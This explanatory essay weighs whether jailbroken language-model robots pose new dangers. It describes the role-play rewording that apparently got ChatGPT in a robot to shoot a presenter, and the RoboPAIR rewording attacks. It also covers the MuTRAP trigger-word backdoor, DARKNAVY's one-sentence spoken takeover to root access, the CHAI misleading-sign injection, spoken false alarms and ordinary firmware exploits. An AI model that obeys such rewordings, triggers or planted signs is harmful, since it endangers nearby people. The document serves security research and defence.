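In December 2025, the YouTube channel InsideAI published a video in which a humanoid robot appeared to shoot its presenter, Jason Howell, with a pellet gun. According to PC Gamer's *YouTube channel discovers a good use case for AI-powered robots*, the robot was apparently a Unitree G1 and the model speaking through it was ChatGPT. Howell asked several times whether the robot would shoot him, and it replied that its safety features prevented it from harming him. When he then asked it to play a robot that wanted to shoot him, it agreed at once, raised the gun and shot him in the chest.

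It is much less clear who moved the robot's arm. PC Gamer reports that a human was helping to send commands but was not interfering with the AI's instructions. RoboHorizon claims, without giving a source, that the makers staged and heavily edited the video and that a person drove the robot remotely. Buckley's *ChatGPT gladly shoots a YouTuber, overriding safety protocols with minimal manipulation* reports that some viewers doubted the video because Howell and the robot never appear in the same shot. Somebody else could have fired the pellet that hit him.

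If PC Gamer's account is right, ChatGPT may have chosen the action, but a person helped turn that choice into movement. That person could presumably have refused to send the command, or sent it without asking ChatGPT. If RoboHorizon's account is right, the model may have contributed only dialogue. Neither account shows that a language model fired a gun through the robot's own controls. The role-play request is believable because researchers have got past refusals in similar ways, but the video is poor evidence of what happens after the model agrees.

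RoboHorizon also objects that the basic G1 can carry only about two kilograms and that its standard grippers are not suited to aiming a weapon. This objection matters less than the doubt about the operator, because an owner can mount a weapon on a robot instead of having the robot hold it, as Throwflame did with the Thermonator.

Later versions of the story left out the operator. Información's *Qué haría un robot controlado por una IA* (2026), for example, described an influencer who connected ChatGPT to a robot and was shot after rewording his request. The omission makes the video look like much stronger evidence of the danger of jailbreaks than it is. Howell had the robot, the gun and apparently an operator, so he could have arranged the same shot without jailbreaking ChatGPT.

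### Recorded misuse and accidents

If jailbreaking gave owners an important new way to do harm, we might expect some of them to have used it by now. RoboHorizon reports that criminal organisations have used drones for years to carry contraband across borders and into prisons. It gives no individual cases, but it describes the drones as human-controlled tools and doesn't link the smuggling to language models. Robey cites reports from Ukraine of military versions of the Go2 that collect data, carry cargo and conduct surveillance. An army could do much of this by remote control, and a model would be unlikely to refuse an order to carry supplies.

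The art group MSCHF did not need a language model either when it earlier mounted a remote-controlled paintball gun on a Spot robot. According to All Global News' *MSCHF Remote Control Paintball Gun*, it was unclear what Boston Dynamics could do about this under its terms of sale, because firing paintballs in a controlled setting probably did not count as harm, intimidation or illegal activity.

Humanoids have also hit people, but apparently by accident. Newsbeast's *Ανθρωποειδές ρομπότ «χάνει τον έλεγχο» και «επιτίθεται» σε εργαζομένους* reports that in June 2026 a G1 performing a programmed spinning kick at a public demonstration struck a small child who had walked into its space. Newsbeast contrasts this with a popular video from Indonesia in which a humanoid seemed to attack office workers. Its operators had programmed the moves for entertainment, but many viewers thought the robot was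 malfunctioning.

*Человекоподобный робот за $100 000 ударил человека, разбил стекло* (2026) describes a more recent accident, on 8 October 2026 in Medellín. During a live broadcast by the Colombian streamer Westcol, a dancing humanoid hit him on the back of the head and knocked him down, then broke a glass display case and fell over. He reportedly had no serious injuries. The preliminary explanation was that the robot misjudged nearby distances while dancing. The article calls the robot a G1 but gives its price as more than $100,000, over three times PC Gamer's figure, so it may have been a different model.

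Only two of the incidents described here, the rifle mount and the pellet-gun video, clearly involved a language model. No one reported an attack on an unwilling person in either case, and only the video involved an apparent jailbreak. This coverage therefore includes no malicious uses of a jailbroken robot.

That fits the sceptic's prediction but only weakly supports it, because few robots yet take orders through a language model and news reports are not a systematic count. A victim or a police officer might also be unable to tell whether an attacker had used a joystick or a spoken request. The accidents show that a robot can hurt people without a jailbreak, but they are little evidence of what a malicious owner would choose to do.

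### People who can talk to a robot but not program it

The argument is weakest for people who are allowed to talk to a robot but have no other control over it. A warehouse might let every employee ask a robot for boxes while a supervisor keeps the remote control. Someone renting a robot for a party might get its voice mode but not its developer tools. A family might let guests and children talk to its robot but not use its app. For such people, O may be empty, in which case every harmful action they can get the model to take is new.

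Barez stresses that his team manipulated robots with basic text prompts and no hardware hacking. That adds little for an owner who already has a joystick, but it could add a lot for an employee who can only make requests. In the RoboPAIR tests, the Jackal and the Go2 refused every direct request to enter a forbidden zone, then agreed every time the researchers described the same movement without stating its purpose. An employer could not rely on the model to keep a robot out of a room if a worker tried the same rewording.

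Language models may also be unable to tell the owner from anyone else. The instructions that Robey and his colleagues extracted from the Go2 describe the speaker as the robot's master and give absolute priority to executing commands correctly. In their tests, however, the speech went through an app on the owner's phone. A guest holding that phone could have driven the robot with the same app, so the jailbreak would have added little. The G1 listens through its own microphones, so a guest who knows the wake phrase might be able to talk to it while the owner still holds the remote.

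A guest standing beside a shelf can push it over without a robot's help. Jailbreaking the robot adds to the harm a guest could do only if the robot can go where the guest can't, lift or record what the guest can't, or make it harder to tell who was responsible. Children, though, may not mean any harm. Make-believe can get past a model's refusals, so a child might get round a safeguard just by playing, without knowing that it exists.

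An owner faces a milder version of the problem when the manufacturer blocks the SDK. Driving by joystick takes constant attention, whereas a language model can carry out a task with several steps while the owner does something else. An owner with the SDK can get this automation from another model. Without the SDK, the built-in model may be the only practical source, in which case its refusals limit what the owner can automate. The Go2 Pro's owner still has the joystick, but the owner of a robot that took orders only by voice would have about as much control as a guest.

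Sceptics can answer that these are failures of access control. On the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, a reader named Michael Gaul responded to Robey and colleagues' results by arguing that people should restrict access to an AI robot as they would to any other dangerous tool. He considered rules inside the robot useful for preventing honest mistakes, but secondary to restricting access. This approach is sensible for a flamethrower or an industrial arm, but harder to apply to a household or reception robot, because much of the appeal of voice control is that people can use the robot without training or an account.

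## The case that ordinary software flaws matter more than jailbreaks

Restricting who may command a robot works only if the robot's ordinary software enforces the restriction, and security researchers have broken into several commercial robots without a password. An intruder who gains root access doesn't need to jailbreak the language model, because the model's software is only one of the programs the intruder controls. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) counts 26 background programs on the G1, including the chat service and separate programs for movement, video and software updates. Someone with root access can send commands straight to the movement software.

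The researchers who find these flaws rarely discuss jailbreaks, which help only people who can already get instructions to the model. Exploiting a software flaw gives control to someone who had none. The same flaw also usually exists on every robot with the same firmware, the built-in software that the manufacturer installs and updates. A jailbreak may work on every copy of a model too, but the attacker still has to get an instruction to each robot.

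### UniPwn

Unitree's robots receive the name and password of their owner's Wi-Fi network over Bluetooth during set-up. In September 2025, security researchers disclosed that anyone within Bluetooth range, usually some tens of metres, could use this channel to gain root access. The flaw, known as UniPwn, affected the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) credits the discovery to Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, and MITRE's official entry, *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), also lists Konstantin Severov as a finder.

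The robots all used the same encryption keys, so anyone with the keys could pass as an authorised user of any robot. The software also ran text from the network settings as commands without checking it. One flaw could affect four models because they share firmware, according to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD, 2025).

Since the attack works by radio, an infected robot could search for others nearby and infect them without human help. Makris and Finisterre warned that this could create a network of compromised robots. Their published demonstration only rebooted the robot, but Makris said an attacker could instead install a hidden program that sent out data and blocked new firmware.

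The researchers had contacted Unitree in May and went public after it stopped replying in July. On 29 September, the company said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. At least some newer Go2 firmware seems to block the attack. Laflamme (2026), in *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, describes installing version 1.1.7 on his Go2 in October 2025, partly because UniPwn still worked on that version. This doesn't show whether owners of the other three models received a fix.

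Nottinghamshire Police in the UK had begun testing a Go2 at the time, and Makris told IEEE Spectrum that the force ignored his attempts to warn it before publication. A stranger near the police robot could have used UniPwn to take full control of it. A jailbreak like RoboPAIR's would not have helped the stranger, because the RoboPAIR researchers spoke to their Go2 through a phone that the stranger would not have had.

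### The G1's connections to outside servers

Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, also studied how the G1 behaves when it hasn't been hacked. He and his colleagues captured ten minutes of its network traffic on 9 September 2025. Every five minutes, the robot sent a report on its condition to outside servers without notifying the operator. The researchers describe the G1 as a Trojan horse for surveillance and argue that it violates European privacy law.

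Each message captured from the G1 robot was about 4.5 kilobytes and contained battery readings, the body's orientation, the torque and temperature of every joint, and the status of the robot's software. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues concede that they could not confirm that the robot sent audio, video or maps, although it collects all three. But *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) lists audio and visual data among the information transmitted.

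The researchers also measured about one megabit per second on one connection, thousands of times the rate needed to send a message of that size every five minutes. Either the figure was a short peak or the robot was sending other data they did not identify.

The G1 shared its audio, video and laser-scanner data over the local network without encryption, so someone on that network could have collected it. The chat service also did not verify the identity of the server it connected to, so an attacker who controlled the network between them might have been able to read or alter conversations with the robot.

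Alias Robotics then ran its own AI security program, CAI, on the G1's computer. CAI listed the robot's connections and prepared attacks on Unitree's cloud service. One server rejected an anonymous login, and the researchers held back a further attempt for ethical reasons. The danger in this scenario is that an intruder could use a robot as a foothold inside an organisation's network. Any hacked computer could serve the same purpose, but unlike most computers, the robot can also move between rooms.

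The company has an interest in these conclusions, since both papers recommend defences based on CAI. It rated the G1's security as the most mature it had seen in commercial robotics, so Unitree's competitors may be no safer. *Los robots humanoides usados por las fuerzas de seguridad* (Piacente, 2026) reports that Unitree stopped replying to the researchers after an initial exchange. A security patch might not stop the reports to outside servers, because Unitree designed the robot to send them. Mayoral-Vilches advises owners to connect Unitree robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks and to turn off Bluetooth.

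### Laflamme's flaws in the Go2 and the G1 EDU

In October 2025, Olivier Laflamme and another researcher, Ruikai, found two ways to run their own code as root on a Go2. Both used the feature that lets owners program the robot with blocks. The first let anyone who could reach the robot's internal messaging system plant a program without logging in. The second required access to a phone to alter programs saved in the Android app. In both demonstrations, the planted program ran when somebody pressed a button combination on the remote control.

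Unitree handled these flaws better than it handled UniPwn. It replied within a day, launched an official programme for reporting flaws in November, and released patched firmware in February 2026. However, Laflamme expects the messaging flaw to remain in the Edu version because buyers choose that version to run their own code. The same openness can help an intruder.

Laflamme disclosed two more flaws on 27 August 2026, in Unitree's G1 EDU, a separate model from the basic G1. According to Xakep's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), he reproduced them on four robots, and both gave him root access to the computer that runs the motors, camera and speakers.

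Laskov (2026) points out in *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots* that the first attack requires a connection by Ethernet cable or through the robot's own Wi-Fi access point. Paganini (2026) explains in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* that the robot's chat service accepted "knowledge" files but barely checked their names, so an attacker could save a program where another part of the system would run it as root. The attacker didn't have to persuade the language model of anything. But the flaw was in software that supports the assistant, so adding an assistant to a robot can give attackers a new way in, even if the model refuses every harmful request. Attacks on the software and attacks on the model can also overlap, as when the security company DARKNAVY began a robot takeover with spoken commands.

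The second attack starts within Bluetooth range of the robot. The robot responded to initial set-up requests from any nearby device, but an attacker needed a secret key to go further. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), Unitree's cloud service would give that key to anyone with a Unitree account, without checking that they owned the robot. Laflamme used the key to make the robot join a Wi-Fi network he controlled, then exploited a programming error to gain root access. He also got one compromised G1 to attack another, but tested this on only two robots in the same room.

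Unitree added the missing ownership check to its cloud service in July 2026, before Laflamme published. An attacker now needs either a key from before the change or an account linked to that particular robot. Unless someone has stolen a login, that account belongs to the owner or someone the owner trusts. The change also broke the robot-to-robot attack in the form Laflamme demonstrated. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, still describes an attacker without credentials, which was already out of date for the route through Unitree's cloud when INCIBE published it.

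Fixing the robot itself took longer. On 28 August, The Hacker News could not verify that any firmware version closed either flaw, and nobody had confirmed whether other Unitree models were affected. Laflamme has since said that Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), an unsigned December article from Modern Robotics & A.I., says that this version reportedly blocks the attack but that Laflamme has not checked it himself. Paganini reports that Unitree paid a $5,000 reward and that Laflamme considered the collaboration nearly ideal.

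An attacker could use false updates to reach robots beyond Bluetooth range. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) describes a weakness in how Unitree encrypts its firmware, which could let an outsider alter an update that the robot would then accept as genuine. The weakness appeared to affect every product Unitree sold in February 2026. At that time, there was no publicly documented way to insert an altered update into the delivery process, so an attacker would still have had to find one.

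### Flaws in other companies' robots

Researchers focus on Unitree partly because its robots are affordable and easy to buy, Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum. They have found similar problems elsewhere, including in arms from Universal Robots, one of the makes used in the BadRobot tests. TechRadar's *Vulnerable robot controllers could threaten worker safety* reports that Vera Mens, of the security company Claroty, found a way to run commands on the arm's controller without logging in. The attack works only if the attacker can reach the controller over the network and the owner has enabled a particular service. Universal Robots has released a patch, but it protects only owners who install it.

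Modern Robotics & A.I. describes three flaws in the Vision 60, a robot dog that Ghost Robotics makes for armed forces and security teams. The first let anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi watch through its cameras and steer it without logging in. The others let an attacker join the operator's session unnoticed, or cut the operator off and stop them from regaining control. INCIBE's advisory on the flaws listed no fix.

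Flaws in a cloud service can reach much further than these. Each Shark robot vacuum had a digital certificate for communicating with Amazon's cloud. A researcher known as tokay0 found that he could use a certificate extracted from one vacuum to send commands to others in the same cloud region. He bought two vacuums and used the first to take control of the second. On models with the right hardware, he could also get the live camera feed, the saved map of the home and the Wi-Fi password.

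In 24 hours, tokay0 saw more than 1.5 million Shark serial numbers in one region, and about 674,000 of those machines sent the kind of reply associated with the command feature. He did not take over the machines. SharkNinja, the manufacturer, fixed the problem on its cloud service in July 2026, so owners did not have to install anything.

This flaw could have let strangers remotely control robots in other people's homes, and it didn't involve a language model. A vacuum can't lift much or hit anything hard, so the main danger was spying. But the case provides little evidence of what hostile intruders do with such access, because the only known intruder was a researcher using his own vacuums.

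The G1 had a similar cloud flaw. Unitree's server also failed to check which robots a user was entitled to control, but the attacker still had to be within Bluetooth range.

A new public database suggests that attackers rarely need to touch a robot. Its developers, the Robotic Hacking Community, analysed 255 robot-specific flaws and found that attackers could exploit 167 of them over a network without a login or any action by the user. They judged that 81 of the flaws could seriously affect physical safety, but stressed that this was their own analysis, not a record of proven attacks. The database contains only flaws that people have looked for and disclosed, so it can't show what share of robots on sale are vulnerable.

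### Tampering by a model's supplier

A supplier can compromise a robot's planner before the owner receives it. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) describes such an attack on a robot that uses a general language model on a central server. The attacker can't alter the model. But engineers adapt the model to a particular job, such as kitchen work, by training a soft prompt, a set of numbers that the robot sends to the model with each request. The attacker tampers with this soft prompt by supplying the training data or interfering with the training.

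The attacker chooses one or more trigger words and adds training examples in which a trigger accompanies an ordinary request and the desired answer is a harmful plan. Training then adjusts the soft prompt to minimise the sum of two average errors:

E[L(F(x), y)] + E[L(F(x, t), y′)]

Here F(x) is the model's plan for request x, y is the correct plan, t is the trigger, y′ is the attacker's harmful plan, and L measures how far the model's output is from the desired one. Minimising the first error keeps the planner working normally, so the owner has little reason to suspect anything. Minimising the second makes the planner produce y′ when the trigger appears.

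Al Nahian and colleagues tested the attack on seven models with two triggers each. It succeeded 97.3% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and trigger. The planners handled ordinary requests correctly at least 99.4% of the time. The researchers also tried 20 triggers at once, and the least effective worked 98.1% of the time. Other words set off the attack in 1.6% of cases.

These percentages refer to written plans. The researchers also tried the attack on a real arm with a toy knife and a toy hand. When they asked it to serve an apple and added a trigger word, the robot put the apple on a cutting board, picked up the knife and cut at the hand. They gave no success rate for this demonstration. The models had at most about eight billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the much larger models that some companies now use in robots.

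The attack still requires someone to give the robot the trigger. The best triggers were nonsense words that an ordinary user is unlikely to say by chance, so the supplier would probably need an accomplice who can give the robot requests. That accomplice would have an easier job than a jailbreaker, because one word is enough and there is no refusal to get around.

MuTRAP works through the language model, so it is not an ordinary software flaw. It does support a related argument, that an attacker who can tamper with a robot's software can determine the model's behaviour in advance instead of having to jailbreak it. A supplier that also provides the robot's control software would gain little from this attack, because it could already misdirect the robot in other ways. A company that provides only training data would gain much more, because it has no other access to the robot. Shiqi Zhang, one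 of the researchers, said in a statement quoted by Popular Science that people "can't just blindly trust LLMs with robots". His group has also developed PROTEA, which checks plans for harmful steps.

### From root access to physical harm

An intruder with root access controls the robot's computer but still has to make the robot do something. Laflamme suggested several uses for a compromised G1, including spying on people, disabling its collision detection and walking it off its owner's premises. The robot weighs about 90 pounds (41 kilograms), so disabling its collision detection could injure someone even if the intruder had no further plan. The UniPwn and G1 EDU disclosures demonstrated control of the computer but not an attack on a person, much as the RoboPAIR experiments demonstrated successful jailbreaks but not real damage.

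That gap may be fairly easy to close for one robot. The manufacturer's software already handles walking and balancing, so an intruder could use it to drive the robot while watching through its camera. Driving many robots at once is harder. An attacker who had infected a hundred G1s could shut them all down or make them all walk forward, but could not steer each one around a different building.

To do that, the attacker would need a program that can interpret each robot's surroundings and choose actions. A language model might be able to do this, and an intruder with root access could connect an open-weight model that seldom refuses. Language models' ability to plan could therefore make mass break-ins more dangerous, even if nobody had to jailbreak them. The CAI experiment supports only part of this idea. It showed that an AI program can operate from a robot's computer, but the program targeted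 other computers and did not control the robot's movements.

### Evidence of real attacks

The available records do not show criminals using these flaws. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-60017* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA found only proof-of-concept code for one of the UniPwn flaws on 26 September 2025, although it rated the flaw's technical impact as total. CraftedSignal's *Unitree G1 EDU Firmware BLE Authentication Bypass and RCE* (2026) reported that the G1's Bluetooth flaw was not on the list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. TechRadar reports that CISA knew of no attacks using the Universal Robots flaw, and Modern Robotics & A.I. found no public evidence that criminals had used the one in Shark's vacuums. In 2025, Mayoral-Vilches quoted a review by Surve and colleagues that found no major, publicly documented cyberattack on a humanoid.

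These statements are weak evidence that no attacks have happened. Several date from within days of a flaw's disclosure, and an intruder with root access could hide a program on a robot that otherwise worked normally. But anyone who doubts the danger of jailbreaks because no malicious use has been recorded has to apply the same standard to break-ins. The case for taking ordinary flaws more seriously than jailbreaks depends on the access they give to strangers, because the record of actual harm does not yet support it.

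Ordinary flaws are also easier to fix than jailbreaks. Unitree's change to its cloud service closed one route into every G1 EDU for attackers who did not already have a key, and SharkNinja's change protected its customers without any action on their part. No comparable repair exists for jailbreaks, because an attacker can try another wording when one fails. But an ordinary flaw stays open until the manufacturer fixes it and, in many cases, the owner installs the update. The Robotic Hacking Community could confirm a fix for only about half of its robot-specific flaws (127 of 255), compared with 90% of those in AI software.

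## Whether bystanders can command a robot by speech or signs

The claim that jailbroken robots are a new danger is strongest if strangers can command them, because a bystander has no other way to control the robot. Sceptics can accept this and still keep their argument about owners. Researchers who study software flaws can reply that in 2025 anyone close enough to talk to a Unitree robot was also close enough to attack it with UniPwn.

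For a bystander to cause harm by speech or signs, four things must be true:

1. The robot takes in speech or images from its surroundings, and not only through a phone or remote control that the owner holds.
2. It does not check who is speaking or who put up the sign, or the check is easy to pass.
3. The model treats what it hears or sees as an order, or at least as a reason to change what it is doing.
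4. The functions open to the model include an action that would do harm in that place.

A bystander who can command a robot often won't need to jailbreak it, because "stop" and "go forward" are ordinary instructions that cause harm only when given at the wrong moment.

The RoboPAIR attack on the Go2 did not meet the first condition, since the researchers spoke into a phone app. In many laboratory studies, researchers test only the third condition and set up the system so that the other three hold. The success rates from these studies measure how often a model obeys a stranger who can already reach it, not what share of robots on sale a stranger can reach.

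### DARKNAVY's spoken takeover of a Unitree humanoid

The best evidence that speech can be enough to take over a commercial robot is a 2025 demonstration by Shipei Qu and Zikai Xu, of the security company DARKNAVY, at GEEKCon, a hacking competition in Shanghai. Their target was a Unitree humanoid priced at around 100,000 yuan ($14,200). Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025) reports that they exploited a flaw in its built-in AI agent, the software that lets a language model act. The takeover took about a minute, according to *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025). The hijacked robot then infected a second, offline robot over a short-range wireless link (OODA Loop, *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks*). The first robot also struck a mannequin when the researchers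 ordered it to.

Qu, Xu and their colleague Xuangan Xiao gave more detail that December at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Hamburg. They write in the abstract of their talk, *Skynet Starter Kit*, that a single spoken or typed sentence jailbroke the robot's assistant and led to root access. According to heise's report on the talk, *39C3*, the robot was a G1, and the researchers got ChatGPT, which interprets the robot's voice commands, to run system commands with root privileges.

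This matters for the fourth condition, because the right sentence bypassed the list of permitted functions and reached the operating system. From there, an attacker could watch through the head camera or change the robot's other software. The attack supports two of the rival views, because it entered through the language model but gained full control through an ordinary software flaw. Unitree could repair that flaw without making the model any better at refusing.

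Whether a bystander could have done the same depends on how the G1's voice input was activated. Neither the abstract nor heise's report mentions whether the researchers used the wake phrase or the buttons on the remote control, or whether they had changed the factory settings. If the wake phrase was enough, a visitor standing about a metre away could probably have spoken the same sentence. If the researchers used the buttons, they had the owner's remote, which a bystander would not have. The typed version is less relevant to bystanders because it requires somewhere to type, such as the owner's app.

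Creative Collaboration's *Some humanoid robots can be hacked through voice commands, demonstration shows* (2025) reports that the GEEKCon robot was on a network during the takeover. The G1 needs the internet to reach its GPT model, so taking it offline would probably have blocked the spoken attack, though not the wireless one that infected the second robot.

The blow to the mannequin is weaker evidence about bystanders than the takeover. Qiao says the team first took control of the robot and then bypassed its official controller to drive the motors. In Hamburg, the researchers showed a recording of a G1 punching a dummy when it heard a codeword. heise reports that they had spent two weeks reverse-engineering the protected software that controls the robot's movements, and had then altered it to unlock restricted movements and add dangerous ones. The codeword worked because people with extensive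 access had prepared the robot to respond to it, so a passer-by who said the same word to an unmodified G1 would not have triggered a punch.

The same researchers also found that the G1's radio remote used no encryption and only very weak authentication. They took over a G1 by radio without touching it or knowing its pairing password. According to heise, Unitree told them that only the next generation of hardware could fix this. A radio attack takes equipment and skill, but anyone who learns a working sentence can repeat it. The spoken attack may therefore add little to what a nearby expert could do, but a great deal to what an untrained person could do, at least until Unitree fixes the flaw.

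Qu and colleagues also combined the jailbreak with a flaw in Unitree's cloud service. They say this let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. An attacker using this method would not need to be within earshot of the robot.

### The Santa Cruz experiments with misleading signs

Signs can influence a robot that has no microphone if its model reads the text in its camera images. In *CHAI*, a study led from the University of California, Santa Cruz, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) designed signs to mislead models that were choosing actions for drones and cars. They assumed that the attacker could not touch or hack the vehicle and could only place a printed sign or a screen in the camera's view.

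Holding up a sign with a plain instruction did not always work. In one street scene with pedestrians crossing, the model ignored a sign telling it to go ahead, then obeyed a sign with the same word in slightly different colours. The researchers therefore searched for good signs automatically. They wanted the sign π that maximised

Σᵢ 1[f(p, g(Iᵢ, π)) = yᵢ*]

Here Iᵢ is one of a set of camera images, g adds the sign to the image, p is the text prompt given to the model, f is the model's decision, and yᵢ* is the decision the attacker wants. The bracket equals one when the two decisions match and zero otherwise, so the sum is the number of images in which the sign works. The attacker needs many images because they cannot know the exact angle from which a robot will see the sign.

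In the first stage of the search, a language model proposed short phrases, then used reports of which ones had worked to propose more, until the researchers had a list of ten. In the second, a program tested combinations of phrase and colour, kept the most successful, and tried similar ones next.

The researchers tested the signs on two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open-weight InternVL2.5, in three tasks. A drone had to make an emergency landing on an empty roof instead of a crowded one, a car had to respond safely to traffic and pedestrians, and a police drone had to find a missing patrol car. They then tested printed signs on a small robotic car in a university corridor, where a second vehicle blocked the way and the correct decision was to stop. The table shows how often the model made the decision the attacker wanted. The first three rows use images that the researchers had not used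 to design the signs.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing (simulated images) | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Search for a patrol car (simulated images) | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving (street photographs) | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Small car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
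| Small car, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The columns without a sign show that InternVL2.5 often made the wrong decision anyway. Signs increased its errors by 18 to 52 percentage points, compared with 71 to 91 for GPT-4o. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was easier to mislead because it reads text better. If so, making robots better at reading text could make them more vulnerable to signs, unless developers also train them to distrust signs. UC Santa Cruz's summary, *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, cites a success rate of up to 95.5%, but the highest figure in the paper's main results is 92.5%.

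GPT-4o's explanations help show why the signs worked. In the corridor, it identified the other vehicle and the fact that moving forward could cause a collision, but it interpreted the sign to mean that the way was safe and told the car to proceed. The attack didn't have to overcome a refusal, since the model would tell the car to drive forward for anyone. It is therefore closer to pure prompt injection, although Burbano and colleagues describe it as a kind of jailbreak.

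Someone acting on impulse would probably do worse than the attacker these researchers assume, who knows the robot's task and standing instructions and can practise on the same model beforehand. On the landing task, GPT-4o followed the complete version of the sign 72.8% of the time. Phrases from the researchers' list in ordinary colours worked 25.5% of the time, and well-chosen colours with a poor phrase worked 6.3% of the time. Preparation mattered less in the patrol-car task, where phrases from the list in ordinary colours worked 86.5% of the time. Signs in Chinese and Spanish also misled the driving model, so a prepared attacker could use a language that most people nearby don't read.

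The percentages measure the model's decisions, and most of these figures come from still images. In a flight simulator, a sign diverted a drone to a roof covered in debris in 92% of runs, but nobody flew a real drone. For the small car, the researchers appear to have calculated the success rates from photographs from its camera, though UC Santa Cruz reports that the signs also overrode the real car's navigation.

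A product might behave differently for two reasons. First, GPT-4o is several generations old, and newer models may be better or worse at distinguishing a sign from an order. Second, a commercial vehicle may have a collision system that can brake regardless of the planner's output, in which case a sign could send the vehicle the wrong way but not into a person. Such a system would not prevent the patrol-car attack, because a drone following the wrong car would not trigger it.

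### Stopping a robot with a false warning

A bystander may only want a robot to stop. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) tested whether short spoken warnings could do this. This requires no jailbreak, because developers want a robot to stop when a person shouts that someone is in danger. In the paper's example, an attacker hides a cheap Bluetooth speaker behind a warehouse shelf and plays false alarms.

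Steinberg and Gal simulated a household robot with 25 functions and instructions modelled on the Go2's. At each step, the model received a picture of a room, a task such as fetching a baby's bottle, and a transcript of what the robot had supposedly heard. They added one of 15 phrases to the transcript. Some were orders to stop, in English or Chinese, and others were reports of a hazard such as smoke or a spill.

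The wording made a large difference. The best phrase, an urgent order addressed to the robot, stopped it 33.9% of the time, averaged over all models and settings. The word "stop" alone worked 10.4% of the time. Warnings about things the camera could check, such as a spill on the floor, rarely worked. A warning that the motor was overheating worked better (10.9%), probably because the model had no temperature reading to check it against.

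The researchers then tried seven sets of instructions telling the model how to treat what it heard. The table shows how often the five most effective phrases stopped the robot under three of these sets.

| Instruction to the model | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5 Nano | InternVL3.5 | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust what you hear | 71% | 70% | 45% | 84% |
| Act only on registered voices | 39% | 41% | 57% | 94% |
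| Treat all audio as unreliable | 5% | 2% | 30% | 10% |

Telling the models to obey only registered voices, as a way to keep out bystanders, helped two of them but made the other two stop more often. The model receives a transcript, so it cannot recognise a voice. In a separate comparison, the researchers labelled the operator's words as verified and the stranger's as unknown, as a voice-recognition system might. The labels cut successful attacks from 11.8% to 4.9% on InternVL3.5, but on the other three models they made little difference or slightly increased successful attacks.

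Telling the models to distrust all audio was much more effective, but each of the four then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazard warnings. Qwen3-VL also kept interrupting its work to acknowledge the false alarms, so 98% of the attacks disrupted it in some way even though only 10% stopped it. Much of this disruption came from the model rather than the attacks, since it was also unproductive in about two-thirds of trials with no false alarm.

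Three different warnings stopped the four models more often (79% to 98% of the time) than the same warning given three times (29% to 80%). Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of an emergency. This is sensible if different people are shouting, but one loudspeaker playing all the warnings would mislead the models.

Better refusal training would not solve this. A version of Qwen3-VL with its safety training removed stopped for false alarms about as often as the original (14.5% compared with 13.8%). The model seems to obey orders to stop because it tends to follow instructions in general.

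The experiment used no microphone and no physical robot, so it left out noise, distance and any check on the speaker before the words reach the model. Steinberg and Gal also point out that anyone near enough to play a false alarm could unplug the robot or stand in its way. A bystander therefore usually gains little from this beyond convenience and a smaller chance of getting caught. Someone who broke into a cloud speech service could stop many robots at once, but would be a remote attacker.

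### How robots on sale decide whom to obey

The most secure common arrangement is to let people talk to the robot only through a phone the owner has linked to it, as with the Go2 in the RoboPAIR tests. But Steinberg and Gal name the Go2's voice assistant as an example of a robot that listens through its own microphone, so what a stranger can do may depend on the Go2's version and settings.

A wake phrase, like the one on the G1, gives much less protection. It is meant to keep the robot from reacting to every conversation in the room, and anyone who has heard the owner use it can repeat it. Unitree's advice to stand within a metre of the G1 may be a bigger obstacle to a stranger, since the owner is likely to notice someone that close giving orders. But this doesn't help when the robot is left working in a shop or lobby with no one watching who talks to it.

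Voice recognition could in principle tell the owner from a visitor. A developer could use the speaker labels from the G1's speech recogniser to reject unfamiliar people, but labels that separate speakers do not prove who they are. It is unclear from Unitree's description whether the built-in assistant rejects anyone. Steinberg and Gal's results suggest that such a check has to happen before the words reach the language model, because most of the models they tested made poor use of the labels. A recording of the owner's voice might still pass the check.

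These checks cover speech but not signs. A robot that accepts orders only from its owner's phone could still read a stranger's poster while carrying out a legitimate order, and the poster could change how the robot understands its surroundings. Signs may therefore be harder to block than speech, especially as robots come to rely on reading labels, door numbers and notices to do their work.

Some robots also have to respond to strangers. Burbano and colleagues argue that checking identity works when only a few known people are entitled to give orders, as in a household, but not on a public street or in a disaster zone. A self-driving car, for example, has to respond to a sign held by a road worker it has never met. Robots like this can't do their job unless the second condition holds, so protection has to come from the third and fourth, by limiting what a stranger's words can make the robot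 do.

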